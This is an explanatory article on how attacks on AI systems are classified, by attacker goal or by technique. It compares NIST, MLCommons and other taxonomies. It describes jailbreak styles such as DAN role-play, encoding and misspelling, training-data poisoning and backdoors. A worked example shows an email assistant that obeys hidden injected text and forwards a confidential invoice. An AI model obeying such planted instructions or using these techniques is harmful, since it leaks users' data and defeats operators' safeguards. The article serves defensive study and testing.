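# Classifying attacks on AI systems by attacker goal or by technique

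## What an attack is and the ways it can be classified

An attack on an AI system is a deliberate attempt to make the system act against the interests or rules of its developer, operator or user. The targets include large language models, which produce text in reply to text, and the products that companies build on them, such as chatbots and assistants that read files and send mail. Attackers have different goals, such as to get instructions for building a weapon, to get a stranger's private data, or to cause an outage. They also use different techniques. One may ask the model to play a character who has no rules, another may write a forbidden request in code, and another may hide instructions in a web page that the model will later read.

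Researchers mainly classify attacks by the attacker's goal or by the technique used. The choice affects what testers look for, what engineers defend against and what a company can truthfully report afterwards.

### The basic terms

Howard and Longstaff (1998), in *A Common Language for Computer Security Incidents*, defined an attack on a computer as a series of steps someone takes to try to achieve an unauthorized result, meaning one that the owner or administrator has not approved. An accident is therefore not an attack, and neither is a test that the owner has agreed to, even if the tester types exactly what a criminal would. An attack also doesn't have to involve a break-in. Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues (2019), in *Failure Modes in Machine Learning*, listed eleven kinds of attack on machine-learning systems and judged that seven violated no access control in the traditional sense.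 In those seven, the attacker sends queries just as a customer would.

A jailbreak is an input written to make a model give help it would normally refuse. For example, developers train their models to refuse questions about bomb-making, and a jailbreak adds text to such a question that gets the model to answer anyway. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, calls a jailbreak "universal" if its added text works across many different requests and "nonuniversal" if it works for only one or a few.

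Prompt injection means planting instructions in material that a model reads, such as a web page, a shared document or an email, so that the model follows the attacker instead of its user or operator. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, calls this "indirect" prompt injection because the attacker never interacts with the system directly. According to the taxonomy, the person harmed is often the user.

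Writers use the terms "jailbreak" and "prompt injection" inconsistently. *Tricking LLMs into Disobedience* (Rao, Vashistha and colleagues, 2023) uses them more or less interchangeably. MLCommons, an industry body that produces AI benchmarks, has described jailbreaking as prompt injection carried out by the user. The programmer Willison (2024) insisted that the two are different and complained that people keep writing "prompt injection" when they mean jailbreaking. The distinction is worth keeping because in a jailbreak the user works against the developer's rules, while in a prompt injection an outsider works against the user or the operator.

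Training-time poisoning happens before anyone uses the model. Developers train models on large collections of data, much of it from the public web, and an attacker who can alter some of that data, or the training process itself, can influence the finished model. The attacker might install a backdoor, for example, so that a particular word or phrase later triggers behaviour of the attacker's choosing. Some publishers distribute a dataset as a list of web addresses, and Vassilev and colleagues describe how an attacker can buy some of the listed domains and replace what they host. In an older experiment that Siva Kumar and colleagues recount, researchers corrupted the training data of a model that set doses of the blood thinner warfarin. Adding malicious samples at a rate of 8 percent changed the recommended dose by about 75 percent for half of the patients.

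A threat model describes who may attack, what they want, what they can do and know, and what is to be protected. Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by five criteria that cover most of a threat model: the type of AI system, the stage of its life cycle when the attack occurs, and the attacker's objective, capabilities, and knowledge. Capabilities range from only sending queries, to changing documents the model will read, to changing the training data or the model itself. Knowledge ranges from complete ("white-box") to almost none ("black-box"). The list omits the attacker's identity, although a teenager and an intelligence service with the same objective will have very different amounts of money and patience.

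### One attack, five labels

Suppose a company's accountant uses an AI assistant that can read and send email. An outsider sends the accountant an ordinary-looking message containing invisible text, with instructions for the assistant to find a confidential invoice and forward it to an outside address. When the accountant asks for a summary of the morning's mail, the assistant processes the message, including the hidden text, and forwards the invoice. It also provides the summary, and the accountant doesn't notice anything wrong.

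Vassilev and colleagues describe an attack in which a model built into an email program forwards messages to an inbox the attacker controls. They classify it as a privacy compromise, but other labels fit just as well.

| Question | Label for the forwarded invoice |
|---|---|
| What harm follows? | Privacy violation: an outsider has confidential business information |
| Which security property fails? | Confidentiality |
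| What technique did the attacker use? | Prompt injection, concealed in an email |
| What weakness made it possible? | The model takes in data and instructions through one channel |
| At what stage did it happen? | After deployment, while the assistant was in use |

All five labels are true at once because each describes a different aspect of the attack. The weakness, which probably needs the most explanation, is that a language model receives its operator's instructions, its user's request and the email as one stream of text, with no reliable mark to separate what it should act on from what it should only read. Vassilev and colleagues compare this to the flaw behind SQL injection, a decades-old attack on databases in which the attacker enters commands where the program expects data.

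Some rows are debatable. The assistant did something nobody in the company had asked for, so one could also record an integrity failure. Vassilev and colleagues classify a similar case, in which injected instructions get a model to collect and leak information about its user, as a mix of integrity and privacy attacks. An engineer might count the assistant's ability to send documents outside the company without anyone's approval as a second weakness. "Stage" is also ambiguous. It can mean a period in the system's life, such as training or use, or a step within the attack, as in a kill chain, which models an attack as an ordered series of stages that a defender can interrupt.

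Rao and colleagues call technique and intent "orthogonal", meaning that each can vary while the other stays fixed. In the invoice case, the outsider could have used the same kind of hidden text to tell the assistant to stop answering, which would have caused an outage and no leak. The outsider could also have obtained the invoice another way, for example by supplying the company with a poisoned model. For this reason, Vassilev and colleagues list prompt injection under all four of the objectives they recognise for attackers of generative AI (disrupting availability, violating integrity, compromising privacy and enabling misuse). *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks* (Maple, Tapwal and colleagues, 2026) also treats categories of harm and categories of attack as complementary. Not every combination need occur, however. Howard and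 Longstaff drew up a grid of actions and targets for ordinary computer attacks and noted that some pairings were unlikely or even impossible.

### Levels of goal and technique

The word "goal" can mean at least four things. The motive is what the attacker ultimately wants, which for the outsider who wrote the email is presumably money. The harm is what happens to people as a result: the company loses control of a confidential document, and perhaps a customer later pays a forged bill. The security violation is the loss of confidentiality. The tactic is the attacker's immediate purpose at one point in the attack, here to get the document out of the company. MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, groups its techniques by tactic.

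Howard and Longstaff separated some of these levels in 1998. In their scheme, an attacker uses a tool to exploit a vulnerability and perform an action on a target. This produces an unauthorized result, which helps the attacker reach an objective. The objectives are mostly motives: thrill or status, political gain, financial gain, and damage. The unauthorized results are security violations, such as disclosure of information or denial of service.

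It matters how broadly a classification defines the attacker's goal. Vassilev and colleagues put every circumvention of a developer's restrictions under "misuse enablement", reasoning that the same methods often work for different kinds of misuse. Under that heading, a request for an insulting joke and a request for instructions to make a nerve agent have the same goal, although a classification by harm would place them far apart.

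An attack's outcome can also differ from what the attacker intended. Rao and colleagues describe an attack meant to extract an application's confidential instructions that instead causes the system to stop producing output. Anyone recording "goals" therefore has to state whether they mean the intended result or the actual one.

"Technique" also has levels, which are the wording, the mechanism and the weakness. The wording is the text itself. The hidden passage in the email, for example, might pose as a note from the IT department or as an order from the chief executive. The mechanism is how the attacker alters or places the input to get past safeguards, in this case by putting instructions in a part of the message that people cannot see. The weakness is the flaw that the attack exploits, which here is that the system receives data and instructions through a single channel. Translating the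 passage into Portuguese changes only the wording. Moving it from an email to a shared spreadsheet and leaving it in plain view changes the mechanism but not the weakness. Removing the weakness would stop all of these versions, whereas a filter that looks for notes from the IT department would stop only one.

Much of the dispute over goals and techniques comes from comparing lists at different levels of detail. The length of a list depends on that level at least as much as on whether its entries are goals or techniques. People who argue that goals are few and lasting while techniques keep multiplying tend to compare broad security violations with particular wordings or named tricks. In an example from Howard and Longstaff's survey of earlier schemes, Frederick Cohen, a writer on computer security, sorted the results of attacks into three groups (corruption, leakage and denial) and later published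 a list of 96 terms for attacks. But techniques can also be grouped broadly, as Howard and Longstaff did when they used only three categories of vulnerability (errors of design, implementation and configuration). A list of goals could also reach 96 entries if it included every particular harm.

### What a classification is for

Lindqvist and Jonsson (1997), in *How to systematically classify computer security intrusions*, sorted intrusions by technique and by result, and hoped that others would use the scheme for incident reports, statistics, warning bulletins and intrusion detection. Classifications of attacks on AI systems have similar uses, and testing is among the main ones. Maple and colleagues point out that anyone who builds a jailbreak benchmark adopts a classification, even if it is unwritten, because they must decide which attacks to include, how to sample them, how to combine the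 results and how to justify a claim of coverage. If the mix of attacks changes between two rounds of testing, an unchanged model can appear to have improved.

Classifying attacks also helps with defence. Siva Kumar and colleagues report that Microsoft changed its development process based on their classification. Engineers began to work through a threat model before deploying a machine-learning system, and incident responders gained a "bug bar", a table that rates how serious each kind of vulnerability is. The classification was also meant to give engineers, lawyers and policymakers a common vocabulary.

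Severity has proved harder to judge. In June 2026 the AI company Anthropic released a model called Claude Fable 5, and within days US officials heard that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had jailbroken it. According to CNAS, Anthropic described a potential jailbreak that was narrow and nonuniversal, while the administration stressed the credibility of the partner who had reported it. The Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using the model, and Anthropic then withdrew it from the public altogether. After restoring access, Anthropic acknowledged that there is no agreed framework for describing how severe a jailbreak is and published a draft of one. The draft scores how much an attacker gains, over how many tasks, and how easily people can find and use the technique. Rating severity this way therefore requires information about both goals and techniques.

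### What makes a classification sound

Howard and Longstaff, drawing on a textbook by Edward Amoroso, gave six requirements for a satisfactory taxonomy. Its categories should be:

- mutually exclusive, so that an item in one category belongs to no other;
- exhaustive, so that every item has a place;
- unambiguous, with definitions clear enough to leave no doubt about where an item goes;
- repeatable, so that different people classify the same item in the same way;
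- accepted, which is to say logical and intuitive enough for general adoption;
- useful for gaining insight into the field.

Howard and Longstaff did not expect any scheme to meet all six requirements in full, since a taxonomy only approximates reality. The requirements also conflict with one another. Lists of attack names are not mutually exclusive, because a virus can contain a logic bomb (code that lies dormant until some condition is met) and real attackers combine methods. Many attacks fit exactly one broad category of results, but Howard and Longstaff objected that sorting everything into a few categories yields little insight.

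They solved this by dividing an attack into parts and classifying each part separately. Each part can be called a "dimension", a term Lindqvist and Jonsson had introduced in their own discussion of classification. Categories then need to be mutually exclusive only within a dimension, so the five labels on the forwarded invoice break no rule. A single list containing both "privacy breach" and "hidden instructions" would break the rule, since the invoice attack belongs under both.

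Categories can overlap even within one dimension. Rao and colleagues note that a single jailbreak often combines several techniques. Howard and Longstaff had the same problem with attackers' tools, so they recorded only the highest category of tool in use. This convention makes the categories exclusive in practice but discards information about the other tools. Exhaustiveness is a harder problem for techniques. Rao and colleagues consider it quite impossible to enumerate every way of jailbreaking a model, so anyone classifying techniques must choose between categories broad enough to cover new ones and a list that will need additions.

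The usefulness of a classification depends on its purpose, and for attacks on AI systems it depends largely on three criteria. The first is whether the classification carries over to attacks that nobody has seen yet. An attacker who reads about a defence can change the wording of an attack within minutes, so categories that fit only last year's attacks offer very little protection. The second is whether it can support a claim that testing was thorough. Such a claim is only as good as the categories, since a tester can try all of them and still miss most of what an attacker might do. The third is whether it fits a threat model. The company with the office assistant has a fair idea of who might write to its staff and which documents they would want. A catalogue of encoding tricks will not help it decide what to protect first. The company also needs to know that attackers can get in through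 the accountant's inbox, which a catalogue of harms will not show.

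## Classifying attacks by what the attacker wants

Classifying attacks by goal is useful mainly because attackers' goals change much more slowly than their wording. Vassilev and colleagues describe the range of effective attacks on machine learning as "wide, rapidly evolving", yet they sort these attacks under four attacker objectives, three of which are standard concerns in computer security.

Knowing what an attacker wants also gives a fair idea of what the defender could lose. In *The security of machine learning*, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010) define a security goal as a requirement whose violation leads to "the partial or total compromise of an asset". They assume that what benefits the attacker usually harms the defender, since the two "would not be adversaries if their goals were aligned".

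Finally, an attacker's goal doesn't depend on wording. A request for malware is still a request for malware when it is rewritten as a short story or translated into Zulu. Hossain, Ahad and colleagues (2026) complain that existing classifications of jailbreaks "largely capture surface form or generation method rather than underlying attack intent". Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which are filters trained from written rules about permitted and forbidden content, apply a similar idea to defence.

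### From spam filters to NIST's four objectives

The NIST objectives descend from work on spam filters and network intrusion detectors, which learn from examples to separate harmful input from harmless input. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, classified attacks on such systems along three axes:

- Influence: the attacker either alters the training data (a "causative" attack) or only probes the system from outside (an "exploratory" attack).
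- Specificity: the attacker cares about one particular input, or about any input from a broad class.
- Security violation: the attacker either gets harmful input accepted as harmless (an integrity violation) or causes so many errors that the system becomes unusable (an availability violation).

The three axes have two options each, which gives eight classes of attack. The scheme was only partly a classification by goal, because specificity and security violation describe what the attacker wants but influence describes what the attacker can do.

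In 2010 Barreno and colleagues used the axes to model an attack as a game between an attacker and a defender, with a cost function C(x, y, f(x)). The function assigns a number to each combination of an input x, its true label y and the label f(x) that the filter gives it. A label of 1 means harmful and 0 means harmless. In an integrity attack, the defender's cost is high when y = 1 and f(x) = 0, such as when spam reaches the inbox. In an availability attack, it is high when y = 0 and f(x) = 1, such as when the filter throws away a customer's order. A targeted attack concentrates the cost on a few inputs, while an indiscriminate attack spreads it over many. The influence axis determines the structure of the game and the order of moves, but doesn't affect the cost function.

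The scheme also helped researchers find attacks that spammers weren't yet known to use. Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011), three of whom had co-written the 2006 paper, observed that real spammers mostly mounted exploratory integrity attacks, disguising their messages. The team instead designed a causative availability attack against SpamBayes, a popular spam filter. The attacker sends messages containing a very large vocabulary of ordinary words. Once the filter has trained on these messages as spam, it blocks legitimate mail that contains the same words. In experiments with a training set of 10,000 messages, the attack was highly effective even when attack messages were a small percentage of the set.

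Attackers can have different motives for making a spam filter block legitimate mail. A spammer might hope that users will get tired of losing real mail, switch the filter off and see the advertisements. An unscrupulous business owner might want to stop a competitor from receiving orders. The scheme puts both attacks in the same category because the security violation is the same.

Huang and colleagues also added privacy as a third violation, in which the attacker uses a system's responses to infer confidential information from its training. They acknowledged that the 2006 scheme had not captured it. Vassilev and colleagues kept all three violations in the 2025 edition of the NIST taxonomy and listed a fourth objective for generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other content. They define the four as follows:

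- Availability breakdown: the attacker disrupts other people's timely and reliable access to the system.
- Integrity violation: the attacker makes the system perform badly at its intended task and produce output that suits the attacker.
- Privacy compromise: the attacker obtains restricted or proprietary information, such as training data, the model's internal parameters or documents that the model can read. Traditional security taxonomies would call much of this "confidentiality".
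- Misuse enablement: the attacker gets round restrictions that the system's owner has placed on its use.

The index to the taxonomy places these techniques under each objective:

| Objective | Against predictive AI | Against generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | Data, model and clean-label poisoning; energy-latency attacks | Data poisoning; direct and indirect prompt injection |
| Integrity | Evasion; targeted, backdoor, clean-label and model poisoning | Data, targeted and backdoor poisoning; direct and indirect prompt injection; misaligned outputs |
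| Privacy | Model extraction; data reconstruction; membership and property inference | Direct and indirect prompt injection; backdoor poisoning; membership inference; training data attacks; extraction of data and of the operator's instructions; leaks from user interactions; compromise of connected resources |
| Misuse | None listed | Direct prompt injection, which includes jailbreaks |

Predictive AI sorts or scores things, as a spam filter does. Evasion means altering an input so that such a system misclassifies it. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker adds training examples but cannot choose their labels. In an energy-latency attack, the attacker sends inputs that require unusual amounts of computation. Membership inference reveals whether a particular record was in the training data, while property inference reveals facts about the data as a whole, such as the share of people from some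 demographic group. Model extraction means learning a model's design or parameters by querying it.

Other techniques besides prompt injection also serve more than one goal. Among attacks on generative AI, for example, data poisoning appears under both availability and integrity, and backdoor poisoning under both integrity and privacy.

Some entries don't fit neatly. Vassilev and colleagues note that model extraction is often a step towards another attack, which makes it closer to a tactic than a final goal. The fifth heading in their index, supply chain attacks, describes a way into a system that could serve any of the four objectives. The taxonomy's diagram also lists three attacks under misuse that the index doesn't: poisoning, indirect prompt injection and "fine-tuning circumvention", in which someone who can retrain a model removes its tendency to refuse.

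### Lists of harms

NIST's misuse category doesn't distinguish between kinds of misuse. Lists of harms do, and they are a second way of classifying by goal. Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025), in *AILUMINATE*, present version 1.0 of a benchmark from MLCommons that tests how general-purpose chatbots handle requests for dangerous, illegal or undesirable help. It has twelve "hazard" categories in three groups:

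- Physical hazards: violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, and indiscriminate weapons.
- Nonphysical hazards: intellectual property, defamation, nonviolent crimes, hate, and privacy.
- Contextual hazards, which matter in some applications and not in others: sexual content, and specialised advice on elections, money, health or law.

Each category's definition separates acceptable replies from unacceptable ones. Under indiscriminate weapons, a chatbot may describe a nerve agent and its use but may not enable, encourage or endorse making one. Under privacy, it may repeat public information about a person but may not give out sensitive details that could undermine their security, such as a home address or a bank account number. Under specialised advice, a reply passes if it includes a disclaimer, and the people who grade it don't check whether the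 advice is correct.

The benchmark has two sets of 12,000 prompts, one for practice and one for official grading, with 1,000 prompts per category in each. Every prompt belongs to a single category, but Ghosh and colleagues tell human graders to decide whether a reply is unacceptable under any of the twelve, without worrying about which one. For the benchmark itself, a group of language models makes this judgement and people check a small share of the results.

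A prompt from the sexual content category might therefore produce a reply that fails because it encourages a sex-related crime. The benchmark would record a violation but not its type, so a chatbot's privacy grade reflects any kind of harm in its replies to privacy prompts. Developers who want to know how often their system leaks personal details would have to read the replies.

A harm list also differs slightly from a list of attacker goals. Ghosh and colleagues wrote prompts for "malicious or vulnerable users", and a person in despair who asks about methods of suicide isn't attacking anything, and neither is someone who wants advice about a tax return. A bad reply can harm either of them, so their requests belong in a safety test, but calling all twelve categories "goals" would attribute intentions to people who don't have them.

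The two schemes also use "privacy" differently. When the accountant's assistant forwarded a confidential invoice to an outsider, this was a privacy compromise in NIST's sense. The AILuminate benchmark would have missed it because AILuminate grades the text of a chatbot's reply, and the accountant received a harmless summary of the morning's mail. Even if the reply had included the full invoice, AILuminate would have counted it as a privacy violation only if the text exposed someone's sensitive personal details.

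### Mapping harmful prompts to cyberattack classes

Hossain and colleagues propose 14 classes of cyberattack, including malware, phishing, privilege escalation (gaining more access to a computer than one is allowed) and denial of service. Their classification is narrower than AILuminate's and closer to the categories security teams already use. They criticise an earlier study, which grouped 448 handwritten jailbreaks into stylistic types such as role-play, for mixing the form of a prompt with the threat behind it. They also criticise another study's list of 13 forbidden scenarios because its categories came from policy rather than security.

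Hossain and colleagues started with 125 plainly worded harmful requests from an existing collection. Six language models, each shown a few worked examples, voted on which of the 14 classes each request belonged to, and the majority decided. The researchers then combined each request with 912 rewording strategies they had extracted from a second collection, which produced 114,000 prompts. Each prompt kept the class of its original request.

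The result is a large dataset in which every prompt has both a goal and a technique, along with a ranking of the strategies within each class. The ranking score combines how much of the original meaning a reworded prompt keeps with how harmful a classifier rates it. Hossain and colleagues argue that defenders can use this to decide which categories to prioritise. But the score comes from the prompt alone, so a high rank does not show that a model would comply.

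The size of the dataset is also little evidence that the labels are reliable. All 114,000 labels rest on 125 decisions, and an error in one of them would mislabel 912 prompts. More importantly, the six models classified the requests before the researchers disguised them, so the labels don't depend on the wording. A company that receives only the disguised prompt has to work out the goal from text the attacker wrote to hide it.

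The cyberattack classes also describe a different target from NIST's objectives. In this dataset, "denial of service" means that someone wants the model's help to disable another system. NIST would class that as misuse, and would reserve "availability attack" for disabling the AI system itself. Two teams could therefore both report denial-of-service attacks but be counting different kinds of attack.

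### What a goal label leaves out

A company that learns it has suffered a privacy compromise knows what it has lost but very little about what to repair, because many different failures lead to the same loss. Differential privacy, for instance, is a mathematical limit on how much a model's outputs can reveal about any one record in its training data. Vassilev and colleagues say that it protects against data reconstruction and membership inference. It gives no guarantee against model extraction, because it protects the data rather than the model, and several teams that tried it against property inference reported negative results. It also would not have helped the accountant, whose assistant leaked a document from the company's files rather than from its training data.

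The same difficulty appeared in 2006, when Barreno and colleagues suggested defences for their classes of attack in work they called speculative. Their suggestions were nearly the same for attacks on integrity and attacks on availability. Against attackers who could influence training, they proposed regularisation for both. Regularisation penalises complicated rules, which leaves an attacker less room to shape what the system learns. Against attackers who could only probe the system, they mainly proposed hiding information about it. The choice of defence therefore depended much more on the attacker's access than on which property the attacker wanted to violate.

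In NIST's taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues similarly classify attacks on generative AI by objective but organise their advice on defences mainly by technique, with separate discussions of supply chain attacks, direct prompting and indirect prompt injection. Organising defences by technique seems sensible, since an engineer needs the same measures to stop poisoned training data whether the attacker hopes to cause an outage or install a backdoor.

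*Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), a guide from the Japan AI Safety Institute, objects to NIST's arrangement for practical reasons. It points out that model poisoning has three identification numbers in the NIST index, depending on the type of system and the objective. It also says that the entries for indirect prompt injection and misaligned outputs describe identical attacks with different objectives. The guide instead sorts attacks into eleven types by technical method, which Kiribuchi and colleagues consider easier for practitioners to use. MLCommons has also criticised risk-based taxonomies, although it uses hazard categories in AILuminate.

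Defenders of goal classifications can reply that decisions about risk have to start with outcomes. Nobody can decide how much to spend on preventing an attack just by knowing that it uses role-play, because a role-play prompt might produce a rude limerick or instructions for making a weapon. Kiribuchi and colleagues accept a version of this argument. After sorting attacks by method, they link each type to its effects on confidentiality, integrity and availability so that readers can assess risks.

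Companies can choose which of AILuminate's contextual hazards to test for based on the outcomes they want to prevent. A company that makes a chatbot for children will want to test for sexual content, while a publisher of adult fiction may want such content and leave the category out. Both can decide without knowing anything about jailbreak techniques.

Knowing the category of an outcome is not enough to assess its risk. Ghosh and colleagues define risk as a combination of an event's likelihood and the severity of its consequences, and they state that they did not develop their taxonomy to assess the risk of actual harm. Their category of nonviolent crimes includes both vandalism and money laundering, and a successful request for help with either would count as one violation. Likelihood depends partly on the attacker's technique, and Anthropic's draft severity scale also takes technique into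 account.

The reply is right about where to start, but it does little to help the engineer who has to fix the system after an attack.

### How stable the goal lists are

If goals change slowly, lists of goals should too. Comparing the two most recent editions of NIST's attack taxonomy is a small test of this. The earlier edition is numbered 2023 but came out in January 2024, and the next came out about fourteen months later, in March 2025.

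Availability, integrity and privacy appear in both editions, but the fourth objective changed. In the earlier edition, Vassilev and colleagues called it "abuse" and defined it as repurposing a system's intended use to achieve the attacker's own objectives, such as producing hate speech or malicious code. The 2025 edition replaced this with "misuse enablement", which requires the attacker to get around a restriction. Jailbreaks fit both definitions, but using an unrestricted model to write scam emails fits only the older one.

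The change moved several attacks to a different objective:

| Attack | Edition of January 2024 | Edition of March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| A user jailbreaks a model to get forbidden content | Abuse | Misuse |
| Hidden instructions make an email assistant send copies of themselves to other people | Abuse | Integrity |
| Hidden instructions make a chatbot send users to malicious websites | Abuse | Integrity |
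| Hidden instructions make a chatbot give false summaries | Integrity and abuse | Integrity |

According to the earlier edition, indirect prompt injection could serve all four objectives. The 2025 text gives "at least three" and leaves out misuse, although the diagram in the same edition includes it. An organisation that switched editions while counting attacks by objective could have recorded more integrity attacks even if attackers had not changed their behaviour.

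Some terms also stayed the same while their definitions changed. For predictive AI, Vassilev and colleagues first described an availability attack as an attempt to break down a model's performance, but in 2025 they described it as disrupting other people's access to the system. A model that answers promptly but is nearly always wrong fits the first description much better than the second. The meaning of "integrity" has changed even more. Barreno and colleagues used it to mean keeping attackers away from a system's assets, so a filter that let the outsider's email through to the accountant would have allowed an integrity violation, regardless of what happened next.

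Over a longer period, the list of attacker goals has grown from two violations in 2006 to three in 2011 and four objectives by January 2024, partly because AI systems can do more. A spam filter can't write propaganda, so researchers studying spam filters didn't need a category for attackers who want a system to produce it. Harm lists will probably grow for the same reason. Ghosh and colleagues already expect to add contextual hazards and have explored bias as a further category.

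NIST's goals still changed slowly compared with the rate at which people invent new prompts, but it is fairer to compare them with NIST's categories of technique, some of which were more stable than the goals. Both editions divide manual jailbreaks into the same eight kinds, including role-play, refusal suppression and special encoding. Only one name changed, from "prompt-level obfuscation" to "prompt-level transformation". Other parts of the technique list grew. For example, the 2025 edition added the poisoning of document collections that a model searches for answers.

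Two editions by largely the same authors are weak evidence, and a changed definition doesn't mean that attackers want different things. Still, the comparison doesn't support the idea that a list of goals will outlast an equally detailed list of techniques. The names of the broad goals have lasted well, but anyone comparing figures from different years would need to check what the names meant each time.

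## Classifying attacks by how the prompt is built

The earliest lists of jailbreak techniques described little more than the wording of prompts. By early 2023, people were sharing prompts online that got chatbots to ignore their rules. With the most famous, "Do Anything Now" (DAN), users told the model to act as an AI without restrictions. Researchers collected these "in-the-wild" prompts and sorted them by style.

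Each team has come up with a different list of styles. *Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, 2026) reviews several of these lists. One has ten techniques in three families, another has ten patterns in five categories, and a third, which covers only persuasion, has forty techniques in thirteen strategies. WildTeaming, a 2024 project that mined real conversations with chatbots, produced thousands of clusters of tactics.

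Lists like these grow because attackers can easily reword prompts and combine styles. Ten styles that an attacker can freely mix give 45 pairs and 120 sets of three. Newer lists are long too, even when they record types of attack rather than single prompts. Shvets (2026), of the security company Palo Alto Networks, drew on 932 studies of attacks on language models and listed 507 types. Of these, 401 come from published attacks, and Shvets derived the other 106 by reasoning about possible threats.

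Maple and colleagues point out that well-publicised styles such as role-play dominate informal collections of attack prompts, while less visible techniques are scarce. A tester could therefore run hundreds of prompts from such a collection and mostly be testing role-play.

Chu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreakRadar*, got a much shorter list by ignoring the wording. They took 17 attacks and asked whether each one changes the forbidden question and, if so, how the attacker produces the new prompt. This gave six categories:

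- Human-based: people write the prompts and share them online.
- Obfuscation-based: the attacker encodes the question, translates it into a language such as Zulu, or swaps in harmless-looking synonyms.
- Heuristic-based: a program mutates existing jailbreaks and keeps the versions that work.
- Feedback-based: a program revises the prompt using scores or other signals from each attempt.
- Fine-tuning-based: the attacker trains a second model to write jailbreaks.
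- Generation-parameter-based: the attacker leaves the question alone and changes the settings that control how the model picks its words.

These categories helped predict how easily an attack could be filtered. Chu and colleagues tried the attacks on nine models from 2024 or earlier, using 160 forbidden questions. One handwritten prompt succeeded 99 percent of the time on Vicuna and never on two versions of Llama 3. Handwritten prompts resemble one another, as do the prompts that programs derive from them, so both are easy to filter. A single filter cut the success rate of the study's most effective attack, a heuristic one, to zero. Two feedback-based attacks, whose prompts were more varied, still succeeded more than 15 percent of the time against eight defences at once.

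Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, could not always reproduce the published success rates of older attacks, and they suggest that newer models may be less susceptible to them.

How an attacker produced a prompt is also a poor guide to what it contains, since a person and a program can both write a role-play. Version 0.5 of the MLCommons jailbreak benchmark mixed the two by grouping attacks as template-based, encoding-based or optimization-based, so an attack that uses a program to optimize a template would fit two groups.

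### The MLCommons tree

Maple and colleagues published version 0.7 in February 2026, replacing those groups with a tree. It is probably the most careful case yet for classifying attacks by technique. It sets out how to classify single-prompt jailbreaks so that later benchmarks can test them systematically. MLCommons stresses that this version is not a benchmark release, and it does not rank models.

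The whole tree follows one sorting principle, which is how the attacker manipulates a single prompt to make a model violate its safety constraints. The attacker's intent, the resulting harm and the part of the system under attack play no role. Maple and colleagues also set six requirements:

| Requirement | What it means | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt-only scope | Include only single prompts to a deployed model | Testers can't tell whether the prompt or the system's configuration caused a failure |
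| Mechanism first | Divide attacks at the top level by how they get past safeguards | Unrelated techniques share a label such as "policy evasion" |
| One attack, one leaf | Give each prompt exactly one place at the end of a branch | The same prompt counts twice and inflates coverage |
| One splitting rule per branch | Use a single criterion each time a category divides | A new attack fits in several places |
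| Executable categories | Base each category on prompts that testers can run | Categories stay too abstract to test |
| Coverage of major families | Include all the main kinds of manipulation | The benchmark tests role-play and misses attacks behind many real failures |

In the paper's comparison with eight earlier frameworks or families of frameworks, only the new tree meets all six requirements. This is unsurprising, because the requirements were written for the kind of benchmark the project was meant to produce. The comparison shows that the tree suits that purpose, but it doesn't show whether the tree would suit a security team investigating an incident.

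To build the tree, Maple and colleagues searched four research databases for work from 2015 to 2025. They added practitioners' lists because some important jailbreaks circulated informally before anyone published them. They drafted the top of the tree from existing knowledge, then went through the collected attacks one by one and placed each in the tree. When an attack fitted two places or none, they first tightened the definitions and, if that failed, split or merged categories. They stopped when a full pass required no changes.

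The result has four families, which divide into eight categories and then seventeen leaves:

| Family | What the attacker manipulates | Main distinction within the family |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbation | The surface of the text, while keeping its meaning | Edits for one prompt, or edits designed for reuse |
| Encoding abuse | The way the text is represented | Unicode tricks, or wrappers such as structured data formats |
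| Overt carriers | Openly stated instructions or roles | Direct orders to ignore the rules, or role-play and templates |
| Composition and ordering | The arrangement of the prompt's parts | Misleading context, or fragments that the model reassembles |

Suppose a user misspells the sensitive words in a forbidden request, replacing some of the letters with digits. An annotator would place the prompt as follows:

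1. It is a single message to a deployed model, so it is in scope.
2. The user changed the surface of the text but not its meaning, and added no persona, order or misleading context. The family is perturbation.
3. The user made the edits by hand for this one request, so the category is plain perturbation.
4. The edits affect characters rather than phrases, so the leaf is "character-level micro edits".

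Classifying an attack by its use of misspelling also suggests a defence. A filter that searches for exact words will miss misspelt ones that the model can still interpret, so an engineer could correct the spelling before the text reaches the filter.

The third step is the weakest. Maple and colleagues want to classify prompts only by their observable properties, but a reader can't tell from a misspelt prompt whether its author plans to reuse it. Paraphrases have the same problem. A synonym chosen by hand belongs under plain perturbation, while the same synonym chosen by an automated rewriting program belongs under perturbations designed for transfer. Testers who generate their own prompts know which method they used, but a company reading its chat logs would have to guess.

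### The argument against lists of harms

Maple and colleagues make two complaints about classifying attacks by risk or outcome, and they name NIST's taxonomy among the frameworks that do so. Their first complaint is that testers can't use such a classification to choose their tests. A tester working from a list of harms may know to ask for private information but not how to disguise the request. Someone writing a thousand privacy prompts could write them all as role-play and still report that they had covered the privacy category.

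The second complaint is that an engineer can't tell from a harm label what to repair, as with NIST's privacy compromises. The fault could be a weakness to encodings, personas or requests split into fragments. Maple and colleagues accept that risk categories are useful for audits, risk registers and communication with people outside the technical team.

Giarrusso and colleagues also argue that when an attack unfolds over several messages, each message may look harmless, and the forbidden request may become clear only at the end. A detector that looks for harmful content has little evidence until then, but one that recognises gradual escalation could in principle flag the attack earlier.

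These arguments work well against NIST's four objectives, which put every jailbreak under misuse. They don't show that testers can do without harm categories, which MLCommons still uses. Its October 2026 benchmark starts with 264 plain requests, 24 from each of eleven harm categories, and then applies jailbreaks to them. Without the categories, testers would have no principled way to choose the requests.

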